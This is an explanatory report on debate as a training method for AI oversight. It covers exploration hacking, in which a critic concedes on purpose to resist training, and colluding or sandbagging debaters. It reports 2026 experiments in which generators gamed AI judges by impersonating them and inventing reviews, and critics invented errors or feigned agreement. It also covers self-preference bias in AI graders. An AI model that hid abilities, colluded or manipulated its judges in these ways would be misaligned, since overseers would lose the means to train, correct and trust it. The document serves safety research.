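Bob gives up reward by cooperating, because he could have denied Alice the opening reward by calling the answer false. The constant-sum guard therefore still gives him an incentive not to cooperate, but it may be small. With $\rho=4$ and a depth of 2, it is 1/64, while the final check can move the score by up to 1. The formal result assumes a *Stackelberg equilibrium*, in which Alice commits to a strategy and Bob gives his best reply. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* therefore recommends several training updates to Bob for each update to Alice, though the extra updates help only if Bob sometimes tries a better reply.

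### Exploration hacking, step by step

*Exploration Hacking* (Jang, Falck et al., 2026) breaks exploration hacking down into the steps a model must manage. A critic that wants to keep colluding must recognise that it is in training and work out that attacks would earn reward and so become more common. It must then concede in every sample throughout training, even though it could attack. Every advantage is then zero, as in the earlier example with two concessions.

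If the critic attacks with probability $p$, independently in each sample, a group of eight contains at least one attack with probability

$$1-(1-p)^8.$$

| Chance of attack per sample | Groups of 8 with an attack | Average wait, in groups |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 0.1 | 57% | 1.8 |
| 0.01 | 7.7% | 13 |
| 0.0001 | 0.08% | 1,250 |
| 0.000001 | 0.0008% | 125,000 |
| 0 | 0% | never |

A single attack makes a large difference when it does appear. With the earlier rewards of 0.75 for attacking and 0.125 for conceding, one attack among seven concessions has an advantage of about +0.55, and each concession has one of about −0.08. To find the average effect, suppose one adjustable number $\theta$ sets the attack probability through the function $\sigma$, so that $p=\sigma(\theta)$. Then

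$$\frac{d}{d\theta}\,\mathbb{E}[\text{reward}] = p(1-p)(0.75-0.125).$$

This is about 0.156 when $p$ is 0.5, 0.006 when $p$ is 0.01, and zero when $p$ is zero. A critic that rarely attacks will therefore tend to attack more and more, but one that never attacks will not start, however much reward attacking would have earned. Language models normally give every possible text at least a tiny probability, but common sampling settings discard the least likely words, which can make the chance of an attack exactly zero.

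The critic could concede in only some cases. Jang and colleagues distinguish complete avoidance, which leaves the reward curve flat, from partial avoidance, where reward still rises. For example, a critic could become very good at finding arithmetic mistakes but never mention a certain kind of sabotage, and its reward curve would still look normal.

Jang and colleagues also showed that reinforcement learning can fail in this way. They trained models to underperform on chosen tasks, then tried to recover the hidden ability by rewarding success, but some models resisted. On multiple-choice questions, a model that always chose the shortest answer resisted better than one that tried to answer wrongly, even though it followed its rule less reliably. The second model's wrong answers were more varied, which probably helped training recover the ability. The researchers trained these models to resist,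 so the experiments show that resistance can work but not that models develop it unprompted.

### Looking for attacks that training missed

One of UK AISI's researchers applies the idea of an exploration guarantee to collusion. A debater that deliberately leaves out a flaw could get more reward by pointing it out, so evidence that no untried strategy would get much more reward is also evidence against collusion. The developer has to search for such strategies without relying on the suspected model to reveal them.

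One idea from Buhl and colleagues is to sample many criticisms from a weaker model that the developer trusts. If that model finds a particular flaw only 1% of the time, there is about a 99% chance that at least one of 500 samples will include it. If the judge rewards that criticism much more than anything the trained critic wrote, the critic has missed something. Whether the critic failed to find the flaw or withheld it, training hasn't reached the equilibrium that the safety case needs.

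The safety case also suggests freezing Alice and training Bob further. If her reward doesn't fall, she probably wasn't relying on a weakness that a better Bob could exploit. This test works for collusion only if Bob isn't colluding with her, because a Bob who keeps conceding would also leave her reward unchanged.

Another remedy is to train the critic to imitate examples of successful attacks. This doesn't depend on the critic's own exploration, and in Jang and colleagues' experiments similar training quickly restored the hidden abilities. However, somebody has to supply the examples, which is difficult for flaws that only the strongest model can detect.

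A commenter on UK AISI's post thinks this difficulty defeats any general guarantee. Suppose a model knows a secret password that the judge could check. Stating it would earn a reward, but no realistic amount of random sampling would find it. Fully solving exploration hacking would mean making the model reveal everything it knows that people could verify, which the commenter considers almost as hard as aligning it. If so, the safety case may have moved most of the alignment problem into one of its assumptions. Buhl and colleagues consider a limited guarantee for a model that is not extremely superhuman. The objection is weaker in that case because less capable trusted models can find more of what the model leaves unsaid.

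### Starting before models collude

UK AISI's plan requires evidence at the end of training that the players are not holding back. Google DeepMind emphasizes the start of training more. Brown-Cohen and Kenton plan to start from models not yet misaligned enough to collude, and to train them in a way that "locally precludes collusion".

The formula for the critic's reward gives this a plausible meaning. For any attack probability strictly between 0 and 1, the average update favours attacking. A critic that starts at 0.5 can't reach permanent concession through small, rewarded steps, because each step in that direction lowers its reward. On this view, training only has to keep the models from becoming colluders, and nobody has to prove that two determined colluders would give up.

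To check that the starting model doesn't already collude, a developer could plant errors in solutions and count how often the critic attacks them. If it attacks all 300 errors in a test, its true failure rate is unlikely to be 1% or more, since a critic with that rate would get a perfect score less than 5% of the time. But this result covers only errors like the planted ones, and only if the model behaves the same way when it doesn't suspect a test. The developer would also need to vary the subject, the apparent author and the consequences of exposing the error.

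The evidence on current models is mixed. When Jang and colleagues gave frontier models enough information about their training, some reasoned explicitly about suppressing their exploration. They did so more often when they discovered the information in their environment than when the instructions stated it. The models were more able to reason this way than inclined to act on it. These results are compatible with today's models starting training with no intent to subvert it, but they make a lack of the relevant skills a poor basis for the safety case. Monitors detected the models that the researchers had trained to resist training, but those models wrote out their plans to underperform, which a stealthier model might not do.

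Misalignment could also arise midway through training, if mistakes in the reward teach the model bad general habits. Brown-Cohen and Kenton use debate mainly to prevent such mistakes, so their argument needs debate to catch enough errors early on to keep the debaters honest enough to catch later ones. If one model is both generator and critic, a new goal could affect both roles at once.

In that case the derivative gives less protection than it seems to, because it accounts only for changes in $p$ caused by training updates. A model's attack probability also depends on the question and on how the model reasons about it. Suppose a critic attacks 90% of errors, then starts to conceal one kind that makes up a thousandth of the total. Its overall attack rate falls only to about 89.9%, but its attack probability for that kind drops to zero, which leaves training with no attacks on those errors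 to reward.

A clean test result from the start of training would then be out of date. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) makes a related criticism of alignment safety cases in general, that work on AI has tended to use them to justify a system after development, whereas safety-critical industries use them to manage hazards throughout a system's life. Managing hazards this way in debate would mean repeating the planted-error tests during training and having critics from outside the current run examine the same answers. Saved copies of the critic from before the change might catch errors that the current critic has stopped mentioning, if they are still strong enough to find them.

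A direct experiment would train a critic to hide one kind of error, then start debate training at several attack rates and see from which ones the critic recovers. Kenton and colleagues tested debaters that were only prompted to mislead, which they call a "relatively mild stress test", and left learned misalignment to future work.

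## Debate training in 2026: two experiments with AI judges

In 2026, two research groups trained debaters against AI judges. The generator could choose its answer, and the critic could agree with it. In both experiments, the critics became harsher with training and sometimes persuaded the judge to reject correct answers. One group, at Google DeepMind, also instructed both players to mislead the judge, which is the closest either group came to testing collusion.

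### Earlier experiments with assigned sides

Earlier training experiments revealed little about lenient critics because the researchers assigned each debater an answer to defend. In Radhakrishnan's *Anthropic Fall 2023 Debate Progress Update* (2023), two copies of Anthropic's Claude 2 argued for different answers to a question about a story. The judge couldn't read the story and relied on the debaters' arguments and quotations, which a program checked against the text. The debaters didn't see each other's arguments, because in Anthropic's earlier attempts models had failed to engage with their opponents.

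Radhakrishnan trained the judge alongside the debaters, using known answers, and its accuracy on new questions rose from 73.1% to 77.7%. Training also made the debaters more persuasive, but stronger debaters had no clear effect on the judge's accuracy. The update lists testing against models that are already scheming as a possible next step.

*Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (Arnesen, Rein and Michael, 2024) used similar questions but kept the judge fixed while the debaters trained. The debaters were versions of Llama 3 8B, a small model from Meta, and the judge was a version of GPT-4-Turbo trained on human verdicts. The judge was about 4 percentage points more accurate with fully trained debaters than with debaters trained only to imitate example debates. The researchers found no such gain for *consultancy*, in which a single model argues for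 an assigned answer without an opponent. The trained debaters quoted the story about twice as much as before, while the consultants quoted it less and repeated themselves more.

The rebuttals contributed little to this success. Across all stages of training, the judge was right 77% of the time with debates and 75% of the time when it read side-by-side speeches from two consultants who hadn't seen each other's case. Most of the benefit came from comparing two arguments, so the result is weak evidence about whether a critic will expose a flaw when it could keep quiet.

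### Gemini models debating mathematics

Kenton and colleagues gave the critic that option. Their policy, a Gemini 2.5 Flash-class model, acted as both generator and critic under different prompts. A smaller model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, was the frozen judge. The questions resembled those in the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a school competition with numerical answers. The researchers hid the answers from the judge and used them only to measure the results. They trained on half of the questions and kept the other half for validation.

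The judge alone solved 66.7% of the validation questions. The policy started slightly below that level and overtook the judge after a little training. This setup simulates a developer using an older model to supervise a stronger successor.

In the judge-only runs, the judge read the generator's solution and voted eight times on whether the final answer was right. In the debate runs, it also read a critique before voting. In a longer version, the generator could reply to the critique. Kenton and colleagues also trained one policy with a verifiable reward based on the hidden answers, as an approximate upper limit on what any judge could achieve. Both players could reason before writing, and neither the judge nor the opponent saw that reasoning.

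The debate runs sampled several versions of one turn while holding the earlier turns fixed. When that turn was the critic's, all the samples responded to the same solution, so training directly compared an attack on a mistake with a concession to it. The constant-sum argument against lenient critics depends on this comparison.

### How to tell whether the judge is still working

If the generator's reward rises, its answers may have improved or the judge may have become easier to fool. To tell these apart, Kenton and colleagues compared the judge's verdicts with the hidden answers, using the *Matthews correlation coefficient* (MCC):

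$$\text{MCC} = \frac{ad-bc}{\sqrt{(a+b)(c+d)(a+c)(b+d)}}.$$

Here the judge accepts $a$ right answers and $b$ wrong ones, and rejects $c$ right answers and $d$ wrong ones. A perfect judge has an MCC of 1, and a judge whose verdicts are unrelated to the truth has an MCC of 0.

The share of correct verdicts would be a misleading measure. If 75 of 100 answers are right, a judge that accepts everything is correct 75% of the time without distinguishing good answers from bad. Some invented figures for the same 100 answers show how the MCC behaves:

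| Judge | Right answers accepted, of 75 | Wrong answers accepted, of 25 | Correct verdicts | MCC |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Fairly reliable | 70 | 5 | 90% | 0.73 |
| Too lenient | 74 | 20 | 79% | 0.34 |
| Too harsh | 45 | 1 | 69% | 0.49 |

The MCC falls whether the judge becomes too lenient or too harsh. The generator's reward helps distinguish the two cases, since the lenient judge accepts 94 answers and the harsh one 46. Collusion between the generator and critic would push the judge towards leniency. Kenton and colleagues count any decline in the MCC during training as reward hacking, so their measure includes both kinds of error.

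### Training against the judge alone

Without a critic, the generator's accuracy rose and then declined while its reward kept climbing. The MCC fell steadily. The generator had learned to write confidently, take unjustified shortcuts and declare some problems flawed. It also inserted comments in the voice of the judge or of "Bob", the critic's name in the prompts. By 30% of the way through training, about 90% of its solutions contained such impersonations, and by 60% of the way through, almost all did.

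One of these solutions concerned a secretary who types letters from the top of a pile. The boss delivers letters 1 to 9 in order during the day, and by lunch the secretary has typed letter 8. The question asks how many typing orders are possible for the letters that remain. The generator noted that any of the first seven letters might still be in the pile, assumed that letter 9 would come next, and answered $2^7=128$. But the secretary may already have typed letter 9, or the boss may deliver it later in the afternoon. If $k$ of the first seven letters remain, there are $k+2$ possible orders instead of one, so the correct total is

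$$\sum_{k=0}^{7}\binom{7}{k}(k+2)=704.$$

The generator followed its solution with a page of invented reviews, including "Bob can't find flaws", although no critic took part in that run. The real judge repeated the generator's reasoning and accepted 128. During training, the judge's written evaluations shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial, though its weights never changed.

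Tricks like these work on many questions. In the judge-only and debate runs, the generator earned almost as much reward on new questions as on those it had trained on. The gap was much larger with the verifiable reward. Kenton and colleagues suggest that a judge's weaknesses are similar across questions, while mathematical skills are more specific. They worry that a few questions on which the judge is easy to fool could therefore have a large effect on the whole policy.

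### What the critic changed

With a critic, the MCC stayed stable for much longer, and the generator's accuracy levelled off instead of falling. Its peak validation accuracy was 0.747, compared with 0.726 for the judge alone and 0.773 for the verifiable reward. Kenton and colleagues express the improvement as a share of the gap between the judge-only and verifiable-reward results:

$$\frac{0.7474-0.7263}{0.7730-0.7263}=\frac{0.0211}{0.0467}\approx 0.45.$$

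Debate therefore recovered about 45% of the gap, although the gain was only about two percentage points. The 45% figure is uncertain because the upper limit comes from a single run. If the true peak for the verifiable reward were 0.7585, the lower end of the researchers' 95% interval, debate would have recovered about 66%.

The researchers compared three judge-only runs with four debate runs. They estimate a 99.87% probability that debate has the higher peak accuracy, but acknowledge that this is overconfident because it treats several attempts at the same question as independent. The stable accuracy matters more in practice, since a developer without the answers can't tell when a judge-only run has peaked.

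The critic conceded less and less during training, even with a default prompt to act as an "Honest Broker", confirm correct solutions and never mislead the judge. Another prompt, to present the strongest possible evidence against the generator, led to the same adversarial behaviour, because the reward favoured attacking regardless of the instructions.

The constant-sum argument predicts the decline in concessions, but the decline doesn't show that the critic became better at exposing errors. Most of the generator's answers were right, and conceding to a right answer is honest. The trained critic often pointed out steps that the generator had skipped, which the judge found convincing. It also objected to supposed ambiguities in the question, such as whether numbers had to be real. Those objections sometimes won a few votes but rarely a majority.

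Kenton and colleagues also looked for the cycles of forgetting that Irving and colleagues had warned about, by pitting saved versions of each player against earlier and later versions of its opponent. The generator seemed to improve during roughly the first 40% of training and the critic during the first 25%. After that, win rates were fairly stable, and the researchers saw no clear cycling.

To test whether the critic had stopped improving because it was holding back, the researchers trained it in two other ways, using the hidden answers and solutions from a frozen generator. When they rewarded it for classifying solutions as right or wrong, it learned to do so reasonably well. When they rewarded it for persuading the judge of the correct verdict, it improved only slowly. The critic could therefore recognise more than it could get the judge to accept, perhaps because the judge's votes were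 noisy or hard to change. This makes it more likely that the critic plateaued because the judge was difficult to persuade than because the critic was holding back, although the second experiment required the critic to defend right answers as well as attack wrong ones.

The critic's skill relative to the judge may also matter before any training. According to Kenton and colleagues, a 2026 study by Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal tested debate without training the players and found that it helped only when the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones.

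### Keeping the critic from overwhelming the judge

The stable results depended on limits the researchers placed on the critic. In preliminary runs without these limits, the critic wrote much longer critiques and won almost every debate, because the judge tended to favour long arguments. Brown-Cohen and Kenton report that the generator's accuracy then collapsed. A likely reason is that a judge that rejects every solution provides no training signal that favours correct ones.

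Kenton and colleagues therefore limited critiques to 50, 100 or 150 words, depending on the run, and deducted reward for going over. They did not limit the critic's private reasoning. Accuracy was similar under all three limits, though at 150 words the critic used more bold type and emphatic language and occasionally dominated. With the deductions, the players' rewards no longer add up to exactly 1. But only the player who writes too much loses reward, and a short attack avoids the deductions as easily as a short concession, so the deductions give the critic no reason to be lenient.

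A short critique may leave too little room to explain a subtle mistake. Brown-Cohen and Kenton consider this a serious drawback, but they worry less about the honesty of a critic they don't plan to release. They compare such a critic to a defence lawyer who makes the best case available whether or not the client is guilty. A solution that survives unfair criticism may be more reliable than one that faced only fair criticism. The critic also has an advantage over the generator, because it reads the solution before deciding how to attack it, while the generator must prepare for any objection. Still, harsh criticism helps only while good solutions survive it more often than bad ones.

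Kenton and colleagues tried two other variants in preliminary experiments, one that permitted draws and one that used frozen critics. Both performed about as well as the judge alone, or worse. They conclude that training the critic together with the generator is essential. They don't explain how they scored draws, so the result doesn't show whether a draw gave the players a reason to challenge each other less.

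The result for frozen critics also conflicts with other work they cite. Gould and colleagues approximated training by sampling many responses and keeping those that did best. They found that adding a critic improved accuracy but that optimising the critic through self-play added little. If an untrained critic can provide most of the gain in accuracy, a developer could avoid some of the problems described here by never rewarding the critic for winning. The two findings come from different methods, and neither settles how much training a critic needs.

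To see whether debate helps more when the judge knows less, the researchers also weakened the judge by turning off its reasoning and limiting its response to fewer than fifty words. The generator quickly learned to exploit this judge when there was no critic. Adding a critic slowed the decline in accuracy, and letting the generator reply to the critique slowed it further, keeping accuracy close to that of an ordinary debate with the standard judge.

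These better results often came from poor debates. Critics facing the weakened judge invented quotations and falsely accused the generator of misreading the question. In the longer version, the generator responded with its own accusations and capital letters.

### Prompting both players to mislead the judge

In their closest test of collusion, Kenton and colleagues told the generator to write a convincing solution with a wrong final answer. They told the critic to steer the judge to the wrong verdict, which meant defending wrong solutions and attacking right ones. They gave the judge its usual instructions. If both players obeyed, the judge would read a wrong answer and then read the critic's argument that it was correct.

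The researchers tested this combination only with the weakened judge. With the standard judge, they gave misleading instructions to the generator but not to the critic.

At first the generator followed its instructions, though sometimes clumsily. Some solutions jumped to an answer that their own calculations did not support, and one included "Wait, I was supposed to give a wrong answer". The critic was vague, missed obvious mistakes and sometimes conceded even when the mathematics was plainly wrong. As training continued, the generator began to ignore its prompt and solve the problems. Its peak accuracy roughly matched that of debates between players with ordinary prompts.

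The critic, however, kept inventing arithmetic errors in the generator's work. The judge often accepted these false claims, so it performed worse than in an ordinary debate.

The reward formula can explain why bad behaviour persisted in one player and not the other. The critic earns more whenever the judge rejects the solution, so its prompt conflicts with its reward only when the generator is wrong:

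| Generator's answer | Critic's instruction | What the reward favours |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Defend it | Attack it |
| Right | Attack it | Attack it |

As the generator became more accurate, a growing share of debates fell into the second row, where both the prompt and the reward encouraged the critic to invent flaws. Only the first row is relevant to collusion, but Kenton and colleagues don't separately report how often the critic still defended wrong answers late in training.

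The generator's recovery is harder to explain. Suppose the critic follows its prompt perfectly and the judge trusts it. A wrong answer might then win 6 of 8 votes because the critic defends it, while a right answer wins only 2 because the critic attacks it. If half of the generator's samples are right, the average reward is 0.5, so each wrong answer has an advantage of +0.25 and each right answer has an advantage of −0.25. Training would teach the generator to keep giving wrong answers.

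The generator's accuracy rose instead, which suggests that right answers usually won more votes than wrong ones despite the critic's instructions. Kenton and colleagues suggest that solving the problem was an easier way to win than obeying the prompt.

This could have happened in several ways. The generator's deliberate errors may have been too clumsy to fool even a weakened judge, or the critic may have been unable to tell which answers to defend. In either case, a more skilful pair might have kept colluding. Or the critic may have quickly learned in training to attack wrong answers because that earned more reward. The constant-sum incentive broke up the collusion only if this last explanation is right, and the published results don't distinguish it from the others.

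In the judge-only runs, which had no critic, a generator with a misleading prompt also learned to ignore it. With the weakened judge, this took about the first 20% of training, after which the generator began to exploit the judge. The generator's recovery in debate is therefore not by itself evidence that opponents stop each other from colluding.

### Why a prompt is a mild test

The misleading goal in these experiments was a piece of text, and the models were still learning whether to obey it. Nothing rewarded them for preserving the goal. A model would probably be harder to change if earlier training had made the goal part of its ordinary behaviour, especially if the model understood that a few honest answers might cause training to remove the goal.

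The generator's prompt also made recovery easier, because it instructed the generator to solve the problem correctly in private and then plan an error to insert in the visible solution. The right answer was therefore often already in its reasoning, and training only had to make the generator report it. A model that no longer worked out the right answer would have had more to relearn.

The players also had no plan to cooperate. The generator's prompt described the critic as an opponent, and the generator was told to make its deception good enough to withstand scrutiny. The critic's prompt didn't mention that the generator had been told to mislead the judge. Each player had an instruction that could help the other, but neither had been told that they shared an aim, how to recognise a partner, or how to keep working together during training.

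Finally, the prompted players sometimes failed to follow their instructions, so training had good behaviour to reward. A critic engaged in exploration hacking would not show that behaviour by mistake. A test of learned misalignment would also need to measure how often the critic exposes wrong answers, since the generator's accuracy could rise for other reasons.

### Qwen models that pretended to agree

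Kenton and colleagues compare their work with an experiment by Wells and colleagues (2026), in which attacks on the judge became worse during training. The debaters were copies of Qwen3-30B, an open model from Alibaba. The judge was usually the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B, but some runs used Qwen3-30B as the judge too. The models debated the harder questions from MATH, a widely used set of competition problems.

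In one version of the game, the generator proposed a solution and the critic critiqued it. In another, the generator then replied and the critic gave a final response. The researchers compared both versions with training on a verifiable reward and with training against the judge alone. They report only one training run, with a single random seed, for each set-up, so chance could explain some of the differences.

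With the Llama judge, debate produced generators that were more accurate than those trained with the judge alone, but less accurate than those trained with the verifiable reward. With the Qwen judge, the methods produced generators of similar accuracy. The Qwen judge could already classify nearly all solutions correctly when training began, so a critic could add little.

The judges' verdicts became less reliable even as the generators improved. In the longer game, the Llama judge's agreement with the true answers fell sharply after the first 50 training steps, mainly because it rejected more correct solutions. The more capable Qwen judge showed the same decline, but it was slower and less severe.

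The critics had learned to condemn every solution in strong language. They typically called the solution incomplete or said it did not meet the standard of a proof, whether or not it contained a mistake. In the longer game, the critic also learned to say the solution seemed correct in its first message and then denounce it in its last, when the generator could no longer reply.

The false agreement in that first message helped the critic win the judge's final verdict, on which the reward depends. But it would look like collusion to anyone who counted early concessions. To tell a lenient critic from a deceptive one, a developer therefore has to read the whole debate and check whether the solution was right.

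The generators could keep improving because training responds to differences in reward. Suppose four of eight solutions are right and the critic attacks all eight. The judge gives each right solution a reward of 0.2 and each wrong one 0.05. The average is 0.125, so the right solutions have an advantage of +0.075 and the wrong ones −0.075. Training still favours correct answers, even though the judge rejects nearly everything. If the critic improved until right and wrong solutions both earned zero, training would no longer favour the right ones.

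Differences between the two experiments could explain why the Gemini judge held up better. Kenton and colleagues note that Qwen had almost mastered the questions before training, which they think led the researchers to handicap it by restricting its reasoning. The Gemini policy had more room to improve both its solutions and its critiques. The Qwen critics could also write several hundred words per turn, compared with at most 150 for the Gemini critics. They spoke last in their longer game, while the generator spoke last in Google DeepMind's.

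One proposed remedy is to have both players submit their final statements at the same time. Another is to penalise the critic when the generator can show that an objection is spurious, but this could also discourage useful criticism. If an attack gained the critic an extra 0.2 in votes but lost it 0.5 whenever the generator successfully dismissed it, attacking would raise the critic's expected score only when the chance of dismissal was below 40%. The critic might then withhold a real objection that it doubted would stand, so a rule against excessive attacks could bring back the leniency that debate is supposed to prevent.

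### What excessive attack leaves untested

The failure in both experiments was excessive attack on a weak judge. This supports the prediction that ordinary models will learn to oppose each other if one player's gain is the other's loss. It doesn't show what happens when the players already want to cooperate. Both groups began with models that had no known tendency to collude, as Google DeepMind's argument for debate training requires. Only the outcome of a mathematics debate was at stake, so the players had no larger shared aim for which they might have sacrificed reward.

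A critic that attacks often can still be lenient, because it can leave out a solution's most serious flaw. For example, it might complain about the notation in a proof whose central step is false. The reward should discourage this if the real flaw would win more votes. But a judge that is easily swayed by bluffing may find the weaker complaint just as convincing, which leaves the critic little incentive to reveal the flaw. Critics that overwhelm weak judges could therefore collude in this way with little loss of reward, even though their frequent attacks make them look adversarial.

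Selective silence would also be hard to detect with the measures these researchers used. Suppose a judge examines 10,000 solutions, of which 7,500 are right, and makes errors at the same rates as the fairly reliable judge in the earlier table. It rejects 2,000 of the 2,500 wrong solutions, and its MCC is 0.7333. If the critic then stops mentioning one kind of error, and this causes the judge to miss 2 of those 2,000, the MCC falls only to 0.7327. In mathematics, a developer could sort the wrong answers by type and look for errors that the critic never mentions. But in open-ended research there may be no list of errors to sort, and a critic trained by the same process might be the only system capable of finding them.

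## AI graders that score their own model family higher

Some judges in the 2026 debate experiments came from the same model family as the policy. A small Gemini model judged a larger one, and in some of the Qwen runs the judge and the debaters were the same model. Such a judge may score the policy's answers too high even if the policy hasn't learned to exploit it.

Early research on this bias looked at judges scoring their own text. In *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (2024), Panickssery, Bowman and Feng reported that language models could recognise text they had written and preferred it when judging. They also tried to show that the recognition causes the preference. In *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias* (2026), Koyama, Wada and colleagues object that this kind of comparison can't separate bias from quality, because a judge that picks its own summary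 may have written the better one.

### Separating bias from quality

One way around the problem is to keep the work fixed and change the judge. Stahl, Ziegenbein and Wachsmuth (2026), in *Generating Constructive Feedback on Stories via Reinforcement Learning*, call the result the *self-preference delta*. It is the score a judge gives its own family's work, minus the average score other judges give the same work:

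$$\Delta(f) = S(f,f) - \frac{1}{J-1}\sum_{j \neq f} S(j,f),$$

where $S(j,f)$ is the average score that judge $j$ gives to work by family $f$, and $J$ is the number of judges.

Suppose families A, B and C each supply one judge and a set of essays, and the judges mark every set out of ten:

| Judge | Essays by A | Essays by B | Essays by C |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| A | 9 | 7 | 5 |
| B | 8 | 8 | 5 |
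| C | 8 | 7 | 6 |

Judge A gives its own family 9 and the other judges give it 8, so A's delta is +1. The deltas for B and C are also +1. If we instead compared each judge's mark for its own family with its marks for the other families, we would get +3 for A, +1.5 for B and −1.5 for C. A would look heavily biased and C would look biased against its own family, because A writes the best essays and C writes the worst.

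Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026), in *Who Judges Matters*, explain the difference by splitting each score into parts:

$$S(j,f) = \mu + a_j + b_f + \gamma_{jf}.$$

Here $\mu$ is the overall average, $a_j$ is how high or low the judge scores in general, $b_f$ is the strength of the family's work as scored by the whole panel, and $\gamma_{jf}$ is any extra credit this judge gives this family. Comparing families within one judge's scores does not remove $b_f$. The delta removes $b_f$ but can leave $a_j$, so a judge that adds a point to every score would seem to favour its own family. Researchers avoid this by using ranks or win rates, or by putting all the judges' scores on a common scale.

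Awuni and colleagues' own data show how much the choice matters. Their judges chose between pairs of answers from four families of open models: Llama 3.1, Qwen 2.5, Google's Gemma 2, and Yi 1.5 from the Chinese company 01.AI. The table gives the share of comparisons each family won, with a tie counting as half a win.

| Family | Win share with its own judge | Average win share with the other judges | Delta | Own judge's support for its family minus its support for the others |
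|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Gemma | 0.543 | 0.459 | +0.084 | +0.057 |
| Qwen | 0.620 | 0.544 | +0.076 | +0.160 |
| Yi | 0.497 | 0.421 | +0.076 | −0.004 |
| Llama | 0.542 | 0.509 | +0.034 | +0.056 |

Qwen and Yi have equal deltas, but the last column makes Qwen look strongly biased and Yi unbiased because it mostly measures how strong each family's answers are (correlation 0.95).

The delta has a weakness too, because it treats the other judges as the standard. If one of them rates a family unusually low, that family's own judge can appear to favour it. In Stahl and colleagues' results, a Llama judge had a delta of +2.63 percentage points for its own family. The published deltas imply that this was positive because Gemma, one of the other two judges, rated Llama's work unusually low, and that the Llama and Qwen judges differed by only about 0.13 points in their support for Llama.

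Bias is easier to detect on tasks with known answers. Suppose a judge approves 90% of right answers and 20% of wrong ones, whoever wrote them. If its own family is right 80% of the time and a rival 50% of the time, it approves 76% of its family's answers and 55% of the rival's. The difference in accuracy explains the whole 21-point gap. A biased judge would approve its family's wrong answers more often than the rival's wrong answers.

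Awuni and colleagues report that *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2025) used tasks with answer keys and found that some self-preference reflects better answers. Comparing wrong answers is also an imperfect test, since a strong model's mistakes may be harder to spot. Most of the work developers want AI judges for has no answer key.

### How large the bias is

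The 2026 studies measured how judges scored finished texts, not how training on those scores affects a model. Stahl and colleagues did train policies, but they used rewards from models fitted to human ratings. They used judges from the same model family as the policies only to evaluate the results.

Awuni and colleagues used 194 prompts and had a judge from each family compare every pair of answers in both orders, for a total of 9,312 judgments. No judge scored its own text, so any bias was towards other models in its family. This family effect averaged 6.7 percentage points, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 8.4. It was positive in all 72 variants of the analysis, ranging from 3.9 to 23.1 points. To check for differences in quality, the researchers also asked people to compare 400 pairs without knowing which model wrote each answer. Two annotators agreed on 266 of the pairs, and adjusting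 for their verdicts did not shrink the family effect.

Inconsistent judging may have hidden some of the preference. When the researchers swapped the order of two answers, the judges changed their choice of winner 55.4% of the time. The study counted these pairs as ties, so any family preference in them disappeared. A judge choosing at random would reverse itself half the time, and one with a steady preference and some random error would do so less often. The Gemma judge reversed itself 78.8% of the time, which fits a judge that picks whichever answer comes first about 88% of the time:

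$$0.88^2 + 0.12^2 \approx 0.79.$$

Among pairs with consistent verdicts, the family effect was 21.1 points. Awuni and colleagues don't treat this as a corrected estimate, because dropping the inconsistent pairs also changes the mix of judges and questions.

The bias also appears in medical advice. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026) had eight models, two each from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and the Qwen family, answer 620 questions from practising US physicians. Each model then ranked all eight answers to every question without seeing which model wrote each one. On average, a model ranked its own answer 1.22 places higher than the other models did. All eight favoured their own answers, by 0.32 to 2.94 places.

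Results for four of the judges show why the size of the bias is hard to compare. The average places below are calculated from the study's win rates and mean ranks. The differences come directly from the study and include a small correction for answer order.

| Judge | Average place it gave its own answers | Average place from the other judges | Difference in places | Difference in marks, on a 0–5 scale |
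|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 1.74 | 4.67 | +2.94 | +0.32 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 1.44 | 3.65 | +2.22 | −0.75 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1.04 | 2.01 | +0.97 | +0.02 |
| Qwen 3.5 122B | 5.89 | 6.61 | +0.73 | +0.64 |

Claude Opus 5 ranked its own answer first almost every time. The other judges already ranked it second on average, so the gap between its ranking and theirs could not have been much larger than 1. Its smaller gap doesn't show that it was fairer than GPT-5.6 Sol. GPT-5.6 Terra scored its own answers lower than the other judges did but still ranked them near the top, presumably because it scored everyone harshly. The Qwen model scored its own answers generously, but the panel considered them so weak that they still finished near the bottom.

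Physicians had not finished reviewing the answers when Ansari and colleagues published, so we don't know whether Sol overrated its answers or the other judges underrated them. But it is unlikely that all eight judges were right about their own answers and wrong about everyone else's. The same models also favoured themselves, but only by 0.53 to 0.62 places, in 200 simulated consultations where they questioned a patient over several turns.

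In *Can LLM Agents Resolve Service Failures?*, Ng, Hong and colleagues (2026) had four AI judges score how seven models handled simulated customer complaints. After putting the judges' scores on a common scale, they found that each judge favoured its own family more than any other. The preference was 0.27 standard deviations for Llama 3.3 70B, 0.19 for Qwen3-32B, 0.15 for DeepSeek-V4-Pro and 0.09 for GPT-5. But GPT-5 scored GPT-4o mini, another OpenAI model, 0.12 standard deviations lower than the other judges did.

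These biases had little effect on the rankings of the complaint handlers. All four judges put GPT-5 first, DeepSeek second and Qwen third. The gaps in quality were larger than the bias, but that is less likely when competitors are close. As a rough comparison, the 6.7-point effect Awuni and colleagues reported is larger than most gaps between adjacent entries in the top ten of AlpacaEval, a public model ranking, where the median gap was 1.09 points.

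Two of the studies reached opposite results with the same judge, Qwen 2.5 72B. It favoured its own family by 7.6 points on Awuni and colleagues' general questions. In Stahl and colleagues' study, where the judges compared pieces of feedback on short stories, it was 2.78 points harsher on the smaller Qwen model than the Gemma and Llama judges were. The studies used different tasks and different panels of other judges, and some of Stahl and colleagues' feedback came from models that had been through further training. Stahl and colleagues give no margin of error for the 2.78-point figure, so it could also be chance. A developer can't assume that a family's bias in one study will hold for another task.

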